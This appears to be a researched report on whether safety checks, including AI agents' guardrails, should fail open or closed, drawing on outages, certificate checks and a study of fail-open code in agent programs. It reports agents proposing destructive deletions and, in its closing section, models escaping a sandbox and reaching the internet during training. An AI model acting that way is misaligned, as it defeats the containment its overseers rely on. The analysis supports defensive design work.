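CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that companies install on their computers to detect and stop attacks. On Windows, a part of Falcon called the "sensor" runs as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can monitor nearly everything that happens on the computer and stop malware that starts before ordinary programs do. But a serious memory error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

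The mistake behind the crash was five months old, as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The first detection rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to look at it. CrowdStrike's tests did the same and missed the mismatch.
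3. On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value for the 21st input. Its validation program approved the rule because it, too, assumed that there would be 21.
4. The sensor read past the end of the list of 20 inputs, into memory that it had no valid reason to read, and Windows crashed.

The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services for large organizations.

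Withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that administrators had to apply a workaround to each one by hand unless they could automate it. Microsoft released a recovery tool that ran from a USB drive. Ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike's count of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

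No allow-or-block setting could have prevented this, because the error crashed the computer before the setting could take effect. CrowdStrike had designed the part of the sensor that reads its rules to cope with faulty ones, but this error got past that protection. The company's published crash analysis includes a standard Windows warning that such an error "cannot be protected by try-except", the usual way for a program to catch an error and keep running.

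The sensor lacked isolation, which would have kept a fault in the check from spreading beyond it. CrowdStrike has since made the sensor verify the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar rule should now produce an ordinary error. Designers can only choose whether the sensor fails open or closed once it can fail this way. Moving more of the sensor out of the kernel would provide stronger isolation, but CrowdStrike argues that Windows can't yet fully support a good security product without a kernel driver.

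Command hooks in Claude Code already have a basic form of this isolation. Each hook runs as a separate program, so if one crashes, the agent can still apply `onFailure` or continue.

In all four outages, the companies had a gradual process for releasing new software, but the change that triggered the failure didn't go through it. Google's policy, Cloudflare's feature file and killswitch, and CrowdStrike's detection rule all counted as data or settings, which the companies sent out widely and at once. Fast updates were part of what Cloudflare and CrowdStrike sold, since a filter updated a week after a new attack appears isn't much use. Protective software may therefore be more exposed to this kind of failure than the software it protects.

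### How a Kubernetes check can block its own restart

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across a group of computers, called a cluster. Each computer is a node, and programs run in units called pods. A person or program starts a pod, adds a node or makes almost any other change by sending a request to the cluster's API server.

An admission webhook checks these requests and works much like an agent's hook. The API server sends the proposed change to a separate program, which can allow, reject or modify it. If the program doesn't reply before the timeout, which is 10 seconds by default, the API server follows the `failurePolicy` setting, as Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains. `Ignore` lets the request through and `Fail` rejects it. The default is `Fail`, according to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*.

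The webhook often runs as a pod in the same cluster that it guards. Suppose it checks every request to create a pod, and the node it runs on fails. Kubernetes would normally start a replacement pod on another node, but the API server must first send the request to create that pod to the webhook, which is down. The API server gets no reply and rejects the request. As a result, the webhook can't restart, and nobody can create any other pod either.

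Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes a more extreme version for Gatekeeper, a webhook that enforces an organization's policies. If an administrator deletes every node, Gatekeeper stops, and no node can be added because adding one requires Gatekeeper's approval. Kubernetes also warns about longer loops, such as two webhooks that check each other's pods and go down together, or a webhook that blocks the networking software it needs to communicate.

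Something like this has happened. In February 2020, engineers at the United Kingdom's Ministry of Justice (2020) were upgrading a cluster, which involved replacing the machines that control it. The first replacement worked, but the second started without its networking software and other essential pods. When the engineers tried to reverse the upgrade, every new machine had the same fault, leaving the cluster dependent on a single working controller. The fix involved a label that exempts Kubernetes' own system pods from the policy webhook. Venafi describes another incident, in which a misconfigured policy webhook caused trouble during an upgrade of a development cluster that many teams were using.

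The emergency remedy is to delete the webhook's configuration so the API server stops calling the webhook. Kubernetes keeps this possible by never sending changes to webhook configurations through the webhooks themselves. However, some organizations run automated tools that restore deleted settings, and Open Policy Agent advises them to plan for that.

To avoid the deadlock, Kubernetes advises administrators to exclude from the webhook's checks the part of the cluster where the webhook runs and the part that holds Kubernetes' own system components. The exclusions can be hard to get right. Open Policy Agent gives the example of ConfigMaps, which normally store settings but which some components also use as locks to decide which of their copies is in charge. A webhook that blocks changes to ConfigMaps could therefore disrupt the cluster in a way that few people would predict.

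For webhooks that modify requests, the official Kubernetes advice also recommends failing open (`Ignore`) and separately checking that the final result complies with the rules. Gatekeeper fails open by default and relies on an audit to find anything that got in while it was down. The audit is weaker protection because it only finds a violation after the cluster has accepted it.

A coding agent can hit the same deadlock on a smaller scale when a hook fails closed because `jq` is missing, then blocks the agent from installing `jq`. A developer at the keyboard can install it in another window, but an agent working overnight will be stuck until morning.

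### Blocked by absence, crashed the host, or acted wrongly

In these cases, checks did harm in three ways. A check can fail to give a verdict, so the system around it stops the work. It can crash the computer or program it runs on. Or it can keep running and do the wrong thing.

| Case | What the check did | Would failing open have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Blocked by absence | Yes, for quotas, but not safely for authorization |
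| Cloudflare in November, newer proxy | Blocked by absence, after a crash in the proxy | Yes, though more bots would have got through |
| Cloudflare in November, older proxy | Acted wrongly | No, because the proxy supplied a score |
| Cloudflare in December | Blocked by absence | Yes, but some React sites might have been exposed |
| Kubernetes deadlock | Blocked by absence | Yes, because the webhook could have restarted |
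| CrowdStrike | Crashed the host | No |
| Boeing's MCAS | Acted wrongly | No |

Cloudflare's newer proxy is a borderline case. Bot Management ran inside the proxy, and its error crashed part of the proxy, much as CrowdStrike's sensor crashed Windows. But the proxy's code could have caught the error and let the request continue.

MCAS, the last case in the table, was flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, designed to push the nose down automatically if the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. Before each of two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots struggled to bring it back up.

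MCAS needed a way to detect wrong input, such as a comparison with the aircraft's second sensor, and a limit on how far it could override the pilots. A rule for what to do when a check returns no verdict would have made no difference, because MCAS always returned one.

An agent's guardrail can go wrong in the same way. If a bug truncates a long command before it reaches the classifier, the classifier may return a properly formatted verdict on only part of it. Claude Code would accept that verdict like any other, so neither `onFailure` nor a fail-open default would apply.

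## Which default costs less?

For a developer who is at the keyboard and has good backups, failing open usually causes fewer problems. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so a check that stops work whenever it breaks will nearly always stop legitimate work. Failing closed can be better if nobody can undo the damage, or if the check stays broken for hours without anyone noticing.

### dcg's three reasons

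Emanuel and Gordon give three reasons for making dcg fail open. They believe "a blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one". They also don't want the hook to become a bottleneck, and they think partial analysis of a command is better than none.

The first reason is hard to accept if taken literally. A blocked command typically delays work by a few minutes, while dcg exists because agents can destroy hours of uncommitted work in seconds. The same README contains what looks like the opposite principle: "A few extra prompts for manual confirmation are acceptable; lost work is not."

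These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the one about lost work concerns the rules of a working check. A command that matches one of dcg's destructive patterns has a fair chance of doing damage, so it is worth interrupting. When dcg crashes or runs out of time, there is no such evidence, and the command is probably harmless. The first reason therefore makes the most sense as a claim about frequency. One missed `rm -rf ./src` does far more harm than one blocked `ls`, but a broken check that fails closed might block thousands of commands like `ls` for every `rm -rf ./src`.

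The worry about bottlenecks is a better argument for a time limit than for failing open. Every shell command passes through dcg, so its developers are right to care about delay, and they care a great deal. One of their sample log entries shows dcg failing open because a single stage of its analysis took 1.2 milliseconds against a limit of 0.5. But a check that times out after 200 milliseconds and blocks the command causes no more delay than one that times out and allows it. A longer limit would also add little delay. If one call in 1,000 needed two seconds, a 1,000-call session would take about two seconds longer.

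The preference for partial analysis is a good argument for fallbacks, such as dcg's quick text search for the worst commands. But it doesn't settle what dcg should do when the fallback finds nothing, and it doesn't apply if dcg never starts.

A better argument than any of these is that a check that fails open leaves the developer where they would have been without it for that one call, while a check that fails closed can leave them worse off. oops-guard (2026), a guard for commands that people type themselves, fails open for this reason if it is missing, slow or broken: "A safety net should never become the hazard." In a command shell, a guard that blocks everything also blocks the commands needed to repair it, as in the Kubernetes deadlock.

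The comparison assumes that installing the check doesn't lead people to give the agent more freedom. Not every developer of these tools accepts the argument. Version 3.0 of HOL's comparable guard fails closed on timeouts, overload and lost connections.

### A thousand calls in a row

The rest of the comparison uses a deliberately simple model made for this report. Most of its numbers are illustrative.

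Suppose a check returns a verdict on 99.9% of calls, its failures are random, and any missing verdict ends the session. A 1,000-call session then finishes only if the check works on every call, which has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000). A 100-call session would finish about 90% of the time. For 99% of 1,000-call sessions to finish, the check could fail only about once in 100,000 calls.

This matters more as agents work for longer. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked per turn in interactive sessions, and found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

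Anthropic makes a similar argument about false blocks in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If that rate applied to every call and each false block ended the session, only about 2% of 1,000-call sessions would finish. In practice, the agent usually finds another way, so a false block adds only one retry.

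The same remedy works for many missing verdicts. If the agent can try again, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the chance that both fail is one in a million. About 99.9% of 1,000-call sessions would then finish, even though the check fails closed. The 37% figure is therefore a good argument against ending a session at the first missing verdict, but a weak one against failing closed in general.

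Failures also tend to cluster. If a check is down for the whole of one session in every 1,000 and works in the rest, it still gives a verdict on 99.9% of calls overall, but 99.9% of sessions run without a stop. Retrying won't help the failed session, because a missing `jq`, for example, will still be missing on the second attempt.

### The cost of one missing verdict

Now consider a single call for which the check has no verdict. Let *q* be the chance that this call is harmful, *B* the cost of stopping a good action and *H* the cost of letting a harmful one run. Failing open costs *q* × *H* on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *q*) × *B*. Failing open is therefore cheaper when

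*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose one unchecked call in 10,000 is harmful, and stopping a good action wastes five minutes of the developer's time. Failing open then wastes less time on average unless a harmful action sets the developer back more than about 833 hours, or five months of full-time work. Few coding accidents do that much damage. If one unchecked call in 100 is harmful, the threshold falls to about 8 hours, which is roughly what a developer loses when an agent deletes a day's uncommitted work.

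*q* is hard to estimate. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the software company Gusto found a denial by auto mode in roughly 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May. If a session averages 100 calls, which is a guess, that is about one denial per 1,000 calls. Some of those denials were presumably false blocks, and the classifier presumably missed some harmful actions too. If *q* is one in 1,000, the break-even loss is about 83 hours, or two weeks' work. At that rate, dcg's default looks sensible if its users mostly risk losing an afternoon's edits.

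*q* is the chance that a call is harmful when the check has failed on it. This equals the ordinary rate of harmful calls only if the check breaks at random. Emanuel and Gordon assume an agent that is "well-intentioned but fallible", which makes random failure more plausible because such an agent isn't trying to break the check. If dangerous commands are more likely to cause a crash or timeout, *q* can be much higher, and the same check can move from the 833-hour case to the 8-hour case even if it fails no more often overall.

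*B* can also be longer than five minutes. In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes an automated check he had built to slow down AI agents working on Zabriskie, an app where friends chat about live concerts. During a concert, every page of the app went blank, and his check blocked the rollback to an earlier version. He had to roll back three releases directly in the hosting service, Railway. His check gave a wrong verdict rather than no verdict, but a blocked rollback causes the same delay either way. If a check fails closed during an emergency, *B* includes any time the block adds to it.

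### What if people switch the check off?

So far the model doesn't account for the possibility that people will turn off a check that stops them too often. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026) argues that every false block makes people more likely to bypass the next block, even a correct one. Blocks caused by a broken check could plausibly have the same effect.

Suppose a working check catches a share *c* = 0.9 of the harmful actions it judges, and a share *f* = 0.2 of harmful actions get no verdict. Out of 100 harmful actions, the check gives no verdict on 20 and catches 72 of the other 80. If it fails open, it stops only those 72, while if it fails closed, it also stops the 20 without a verdict, for a total of 92.

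But suppose the stops annoy people so much that they switch off the fail-closed check for 22% of their use. It then stops only 78% of the 92, which is 72, and the advantage has gone. In general, failing closed loses its advantage once the share of use with the check switched off exceeds

*f* / ((1 − *f*) × *c* + *f*)

If the check returns no verdict on only one harmful action in 1,000 (*f* = 0.001), that limit is about 0.11%. A developer who works 2,000 hours a year would reach it by switching off the check for a little over two hours. With *f* = 0.2, the limit is about 435 hours, or 11 working weeks. A check that rarely breaks on harmful actions gains almost nothing by failing closed, and that gain can be lost if even slight annoyance leads developers to switch the check off briefly.

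A *c* of 0.9 is realistic for a good check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Using that version's 0.83 instead of 0.9 barely changes the limits, which become 0.12% and 23%, so the result depends almost entirely on *f*.

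Disabled checks should count against failing closed only when failing closed is the reason people disabled them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, a share above both limits. But people choose that mode for many reasons, including ordinary approval prompts, and Anthropic doesn't attribute any of that use to broken checks. The figure shows that many people will work without protection, but not how many would do so because a check failed closed.

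The length of time a check is off is also an imperfect measure of risk. Someone might switch it off for ten minutes to run a risky database change, and those ten minutes could contain most of the week's danger.

The model also overstates the benefit of failing closed for some tools. It assumes that failing closed stops every harmful action that gets no verdict, but some tools ask the user instead. finisky notes in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* that an unstable classifier can repeatedly push auto mode back to manual approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If users did no better when a check broke, failing closed would stop about 3 of the 20 unjudged actions in the example, and it would lose its advantage once people switched off the check for about 4% of their use.

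Users might pay more attention to a rare message that the safety check has failed. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Still, a team that wants the full benefit of failing closed should make sure the action stops.

### An irreversible deletion

dcg's claim about disruption does badly against a command that nobody can undo. *The blast radius principle* (2026) gives an example in which an agent, asked to tidy up a half-finished migration, proposes a short list of deletions. Most are routine, but the last command is `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The final `~/` is the user's home folder, so the command would delete their documents, local code and login keys along with three unwanted project folders.

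Suppose the user has no backup and would need 1,000 hours to replace what they lost. If a stop takes five minutes, failing open loses less time on average only if fewer than about one in 12,000 unchecked calls does this kind of damage. If last night's backup cuts the loss to three hours, failing open loses less time as long as fewer than one in 37 does. The backup raises the threshold by a factor of more than 300 for the same check.

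A team deciding how its guardrail should fail might therefore start by checking its backups. Version control also helps, but it only protects committed work, and a copy stored in the home folder is lost if that folder is deleted.

Some harms can't be repaired. Anthropic graded unintended actions from 0 to 10, where 0 is something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible, company-wide harm such as leaking all of a company's source code, which no backup can undo. The average loss is also a poor guide when one bad outcome could put a company out of business. A large firm can absorb the loss of a database, but a startup with only one may reasonably accept hundreds of unnecessary stops to avoid losing it.

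Anthropic describes a long session from its own use of Claude Code in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the classifier had returned no verdict, failing closed would have delayed one session, while failing open would have put many people's work at risk.

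Engineers already make this calculation informally. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. He told Vorwerck that you have to weigh the time you save against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". Anthropic also recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production.

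### An overnight run

Failing open seems at first to make the most sense for an unattended run. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests (proposed code changes) to review in the morning. If the agent's safety check had broken soon after he went to bed and failed closed, he might have woken up to almost no finished work.

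Suppose the check breaks halfway through the night, and stopping the agent wastes 3.5 hours. Even if we value those hours as highly as a person's time, failing open seems far better under the formula for a single call. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful action would have to do more than about 35,000 hours' worth of harm for stopping to be the better default.

But that formula compares one stop with one unchecked call. If the fault lasts until morning, one stop ends the run, while failing open leaves every remaining call unchecked. With 500 calls still to come, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 5%. Failing open is then the better default only if a harmful action does less damage than losing about 70 hours of work, or about 7 hours if one call in 1,000 is harmful. Losing half a night's work is annoying, but the loss has a known limit. If the check fails open, nobody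 is awake to notice the first mistake before the agent builds on it.

Anthropic accepts losing unattended runs in a related situation. If auto mode's classifier is working but reaches its limit on denials in a session without an interface, Claude Code terminates the session because there is nobody to ask.

Whether Zhou should prefer the stop depends on what else protects him. Engineers at Nuro deny the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, outright in their settings, and these rules still apply when a hook or classifier breaks. Letting the agent continue overnight could be reasonable if rules like these block the worst deletions and the agent is confined to a project under version control, but probably not if it has access to a production database.

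The same calculation applies during the day if nobody notices the fault. Suppose dcg breaks on Monday and its user makes 10,000 more calls before finding out. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, failing open exposes the user to one harmful action on average. If dcg had failed closed, the user would have spent perhaps five minutes on Monday finding and fixing the fault. dcg's default is much easier to defend if its warnings reach someone who will act on them. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* suggests asking, for every protective control, whether anyone would notice if it broke, and how soon.

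dcg faces this danger whichever default it uses. Emanuel and Gordon warn that Claude Code can silently delete dcg's hook when rewriting its settings file. Without the hook, dcg never runs, so its default has no effect. They recommend having the shell's startup file check for the hook and print a warning if it is missing.

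## When does failing open defeat the check?

Failing open defeats a check that tends to break on the actions it is meant to stop. A program can also fail open by accident if it records a broken check as an approval. The harm is worst if nobody notices the fault or nobody can undo the result. The comparison in the previous section favored failing open largely because it assumed random failures and repairable losses.

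### Failures that aren't random

A command that is hard to analyze is often risky too. For example, `ls` is easy to parse and can't delete anything, while a shell command that contains a Python program is much harder to parse and can do almost anything the user can.

In an invented example, one call in 10,000 is harmful, and the check gives no verdict on one in 1,000 harmless calls but one in 10 harmful ones. Out of a million calls, about 1,000 harmless ones and 10 harmful ones get no verdict. The check still gives a verdict on 99.9% of calls, but about one in 100 of the calls without a verdict is harmful, a hundred times the usual rate. By the earlier estimate, failing closed is then the better default for anyone who could lose more than about a day's work.

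Someone who wants a harmful action to go through may also break the check on purpose.

dcg's fallback text search is reasonable protection against an honest slip such as `rm -rf ./src`. It is weaker for an agent that reads web pages and files written by strangers, because what the agent reads can influence what it proposes.

### What happened to web certificate checks

Web browsers failed open in this way for years, on billions of connections. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by an organization called a certificate authority (CA). Anyone who steals the matching secret key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The owner can ask the CA to revoke the certificate early, but browsers then need a way to check for this. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser queries the CA's server while connecting to the site and gets back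 a signed answer.

If the server didn't answer, browsers generally accepted the certificate anyway. Browser developers call this "soft-fail", and they call refusing the certificate "hard-fail". Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, explained the reasons for soft-fail in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), on his blog ImperialViolet:

- **Login pages on public Wi-Fi.** A hotel's login page often uses a secure connection but blocks all other traffic, including queries to the CA. With hard-fail, guests couldn't log in, because the browser would need the internet to check the page that gives access to the internet.
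- **Ordinary network errors.** Some queries fail for no particular reason, and each one would become an error for the user.
- **Dependence on the CA.** An outage at one CA would take down many websites at once. Attackers would then have a reason to target its servers, and Langley doubted that CAs could afford the defenses.

These are good reasons, and the hotel login is much like the Kubernetes deadlock. But Langley thought soft-fail checks were useless for websites. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared them to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", which works 99% of the time but only when you don't need it. To misuse a stolen certificate, an attacker generally has to intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the check too.

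Meanwhile, the checks slowed down pages, because the median successful query took about 300 milliseconds and the mean nearly a second. The queries also revealed to the CA which sites people were visiting.

*Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, from Steve Gibson's software company GRC, defends soft-fail, arguing that not every attacker can block the check. Langley accepted a version of this for signed programs and documents. Someone who can email you a malicious file usually can't interfere with your connection to the CA, so even a check that fails open makes the attack considerably harder. But for websites, he argued that the few attackers who couldn't block the check had other ways around it.

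The disagreement was therefore about whether the thing that makes an action dangerous also makes the check fail. This is also a useful question to ask about an agent's guardrail. A missing `jq` is unrelated to the command the agent proposes, but a parsing failure is related to it. So for a single call, the case for failing closed is stronger when the check can't parse the command than when `jq` is missing.

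Browsers increasingly stopped checking with the CA and used lists of revoked certificates downloaded in advance, rather than switching to hard-fail. Chrome began sending its users a short list through its update system. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas an attacker has to block an online check only during the attack. Langley invited CAs to add to the list because, as he wrote in a follow-up on ImperialViolet (2014), it would be better than nothing, "which is what browsers otherwise have with soft-fail".

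According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Chrome's list covers only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%. Mozilla's own system, also called CRLite, compresses the full set of publicly logged revocations into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Firefox stores the data on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users from Firefox 137, and planned to stop using OCSP for ordinary website certificates in version 142.

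CAs were also moving away from OCSP. ISRG, the parent organization of the large CA Let's Encrypt, records that an industry vote in August 2023 made OCSP optional. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy and simpler infrastructure as the reasons and doesn't mention soft-fail. But *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) supports the decision partly because OCSP was by then "not making anyone more secure".

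A list on the user's own computer replaced the fail-open check, rather than a check that fails closed. The browser therefore no longer depends on a distant server when it connects. The list may be several hours out of date, but that is a smaller problem than having no answer.

### Failing open by accident

The browser makers at least chose soft-fail deliberately. In agent software, failing open is often a programming mistake.

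In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model and act on its reply, for example to choose a tool or judge whether an action is allowed. For each call, an AI agent used a description of the call's purpose, but not the code, to work out what the surrounding program ought to guarantee. A second agent listed what the code actually enforced, and a third compared the two. Human reviewers checked the results at every step, in full or on a sample. Keeping the code from the first agent was sensible, because someone who has read a program tends to overlook what its developers overlooked.

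The comparison produced 2,699 expected guarantees, and the code fell short on 1,697 of them. In 146 of these gaps, spread over 30 of the 40 programs, the program should have rejected an invalid reply but instead substituted a default or passed the failure on as a normal result. The researchers call this fail-open handling. It accounted for 57 (44%) of the 130 gaps they rated "conflicting", meaning that the code permits what the guarantee forbids.

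Not all of those 146 gaps are guardrails that let dangerous actions through. For example, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, skips a tool call if the model's reply doesn't contain "yes". This handles unclear replies poorly, but the default is to do nothing.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, is a much clearer case. It has an optional policy enforcer that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer allow, deny or ask the user. If the agent proposes `rm -rf ./src` and the request to the model fails, the enforcer returns "allow". It does the same if the reply is empty or doesn't parse. The code can return a result in six ways: five let the call through, and only the sixth, a reply that parses, can stop it.

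Gemini CLI also has two later guards that fail closed when a check reports an error, but they never act on these failures because the enforcer has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. A reviewer who looked only at the later guards would wrongly conclude that the system fails closed. Cloudflare's older proxy had a similar flaw in how it handled bot scores.

A program can also fail closed for one fault and open for another. STORM, which researches and writes articles, asks a model for a yes or no on whether a user's topic is appropriate. STORM rejects the topic if the request crashes, but approves it after any reply that doesn't start with "No", including a refusal to answer.

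In *Fail-Closed*, Bob (2026) describes the same kind of bug in gptme, another agent. gptme can ask the user's code editor for permission before each tool call. Three parts of its code approved the call if that request timed out, lost its connection or got a malformed response. The fix changed three lines. gptme still runs without restrictions if the user hasn't set up a permission system, which Bob kept so that existing installations would keep working.

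Bob also answers three excuses for writing code this way:

1. **The user wants the agent to keep running.** They also want to keep their files, Bob replies, and an agent that stops at least won't delete a production database.
2. **Denying on every error would be annoying.** If errors are frequent enough to annoy people, the developer should make the permission system more reliable.
3. **The user is watching anyway.** People install a permission system because they aren't watching every action.

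The third answer is convincing, especially since the human testers in Anthropic's experiment caught so few dangerous commands. The second is fine if the developer runs the permission system, but it doesn't help much with a hotel's Wi-Fi.

Weng and colleagues also provide the best evidence that accidental fail-open handling may matter less than it sounds. They traced by hand whether a bad reply could reach code that would act on it without passing another check, and judged 23 of the 146 gaps exploitable. They found that the missing guarantee would not have stopped the attack in any of those 23 cases and would have narrowed it in only one.

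A much more serious kind of gap appeared in 138 cases, where a program ran whatever action the model proposed without checking that it was among those on offer. Only 26 of these cases were exploitable, but this check would have stopped the attack in 19 of them and narrowed it in four more. Developers with limited time should probably fix this gap first.

These figures are only partly reassuring, for two reasons. The researchers looked for harm that starts with a bad reply, caused by an attacker or by the model's own error. A dropped connection produces no reply, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary outages. The researchers also excluded faults that appear only when someone changes the default settings, which probably ruled out Gemini CLI's enforcer because users have to turn it on. Those users are presumably the ones who most want their tool calls checked.

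Someone who favors failing open can reasonably say that these are bugs, and that bugs don't count against a deliberate choice. *CWE-636*, the entry on failing open in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, partly supports this. It noted in 2008 that most publicly reported cases came from implementation errors, but also that design problems are rarely reported. A deliberate fail-open design can keep "no verdict" separate from "allow", so that the next guard still runs its own check. Gemini CLI's enforcer could have done this and still left the final decision to the rest of the program.

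### A broken hook that looked clean

Even a check that prints a warning can fail silently. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* gives a first-hand account from a developer who had a commit hook, a program that the version-control system Git runs before it records a change. The hook searched each change for passwords and confidential text, using a list of patterns from a helper program.

The helper needed software that was sometimes missing. When it was, the helper failed and returned nothing, which the hook treated as an empty list of patterns. With no patterns to search for, the hook found no matches and exited with code 0, so Git recorded the change. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* notes that the hook could not distinguish a broken check from the absence of danger.

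The hook did print a message about the missing software, but the message scrolled past while the commit went through, and nobody saw it. dcg's warnings could go unread in the same way.

The fault was also intermittent. The developer's computer had three versions of Python, and the one in everyday use had the piece the hook needed. The hook worked in normal sessions and failed only in sessions that used another version, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault. The developer discovered the extent of the problem in a later audit.

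In the rebuilt version, the helper sends an explicit success marker along with its patterns, and the hook blocks the commit if the marker is missing. It also blocks the commit if its settings are missing or belong to a different version. The helper now needs only the software that comes with Python, so the original fault can't recur. The developer argues for blocking because a stopped commit delays work by minutes, while one leaked password or client's name can ruin a reputation.

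MITRE's entry warns that, at a minimum, failing open gives administrators a false sense of security. The developer with the broken hook was arguably worse off than one with no hook, who would have known to look for passwords before committing.

Supporters of failing open reply that the problem was the hook failing silently. A hook that can detect its own failure could let the commit through and give the developer an alert that is harder to miss. That might well be enough for a commit, because the change normally stays on the developer's computer until someone uploads it to a shared server, which leaves time to remove the password. But if an agent commits and uploads in a single command, there is no time to remove the password before the upload.

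Failing closed doesn't prevent every silent failure either, since a misnamed hook that Claude Code never calls can't block anything. Only regular testing that the check runs would reveal the problem.

### Damage that nobody can undo

Security guidance tends to treat failing open as a defect. In 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its list of the ten main risks to web applications. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in the category, including "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarizes the remedy as designing systems to fail closed, so that security controls stay in force when something goes wrong.

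If a web application's access check breaks and the application shows a stranger someone's medical records, repairing the check doesn't undo the disclosure. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person creates the same problem.

OWASP's advice also covers actions that fail partway through. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), failing closed then means rolling back the whole transaction. That would avoid the half-finished database change mentioned earlier, but only if the system can reverse the steps already completed, and a sent email can't be reversed.

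OWASP's category is a weaker argument against fail-open guardrails than it first appears. It is meant for web applications, which take requests from strangers, whereas a command guard on a developer's laptop mostly catches mistakes. The category also includes uncaught errors and attempts to use missing data, which is how Google's Service Control crashed and blocked ordinary requests around the world. A check that takes down a service when it fails is therefore also mishandling an exceptional condition. MITRE defines failing open as falling back to a state that is less secure than the other options available, so a designer still has to work out what those options are. For example, shutting down was hardly the safe option in the Finnish town that lost its heating.

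In 2026, OpenAI twice made something like a fail-closed decision for a large part of its research. In July, some of its models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Heath (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

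On September 20, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. It contacted an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with work in which those models used tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1.

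When a model escaped OpenAI's sandbox, the escape itself was a miss. The missing verdict came afterward, when OpenAI had to decide whether it could still trust its containment. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration, but The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that the company never established the exact escape route. OpenAI didn't know whether the next run would stay inside the sandbox, so it stopped the runs.

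OpenAI's later findings suggest that stopping was right. After the July incident, it had cut many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for logging, performance data and authentication. It then had AI agents test the remaining services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. If training had continued, the models would have been running while those vulnerabilities were still open.

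OpenAI resumed before its sandbox was perfect. On October 23, more than three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. By then, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that a failure in one need not lead to harm, and acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow down releases. Most of this is the account of OpenAI itself, which has an obvious interest in appearing careful.

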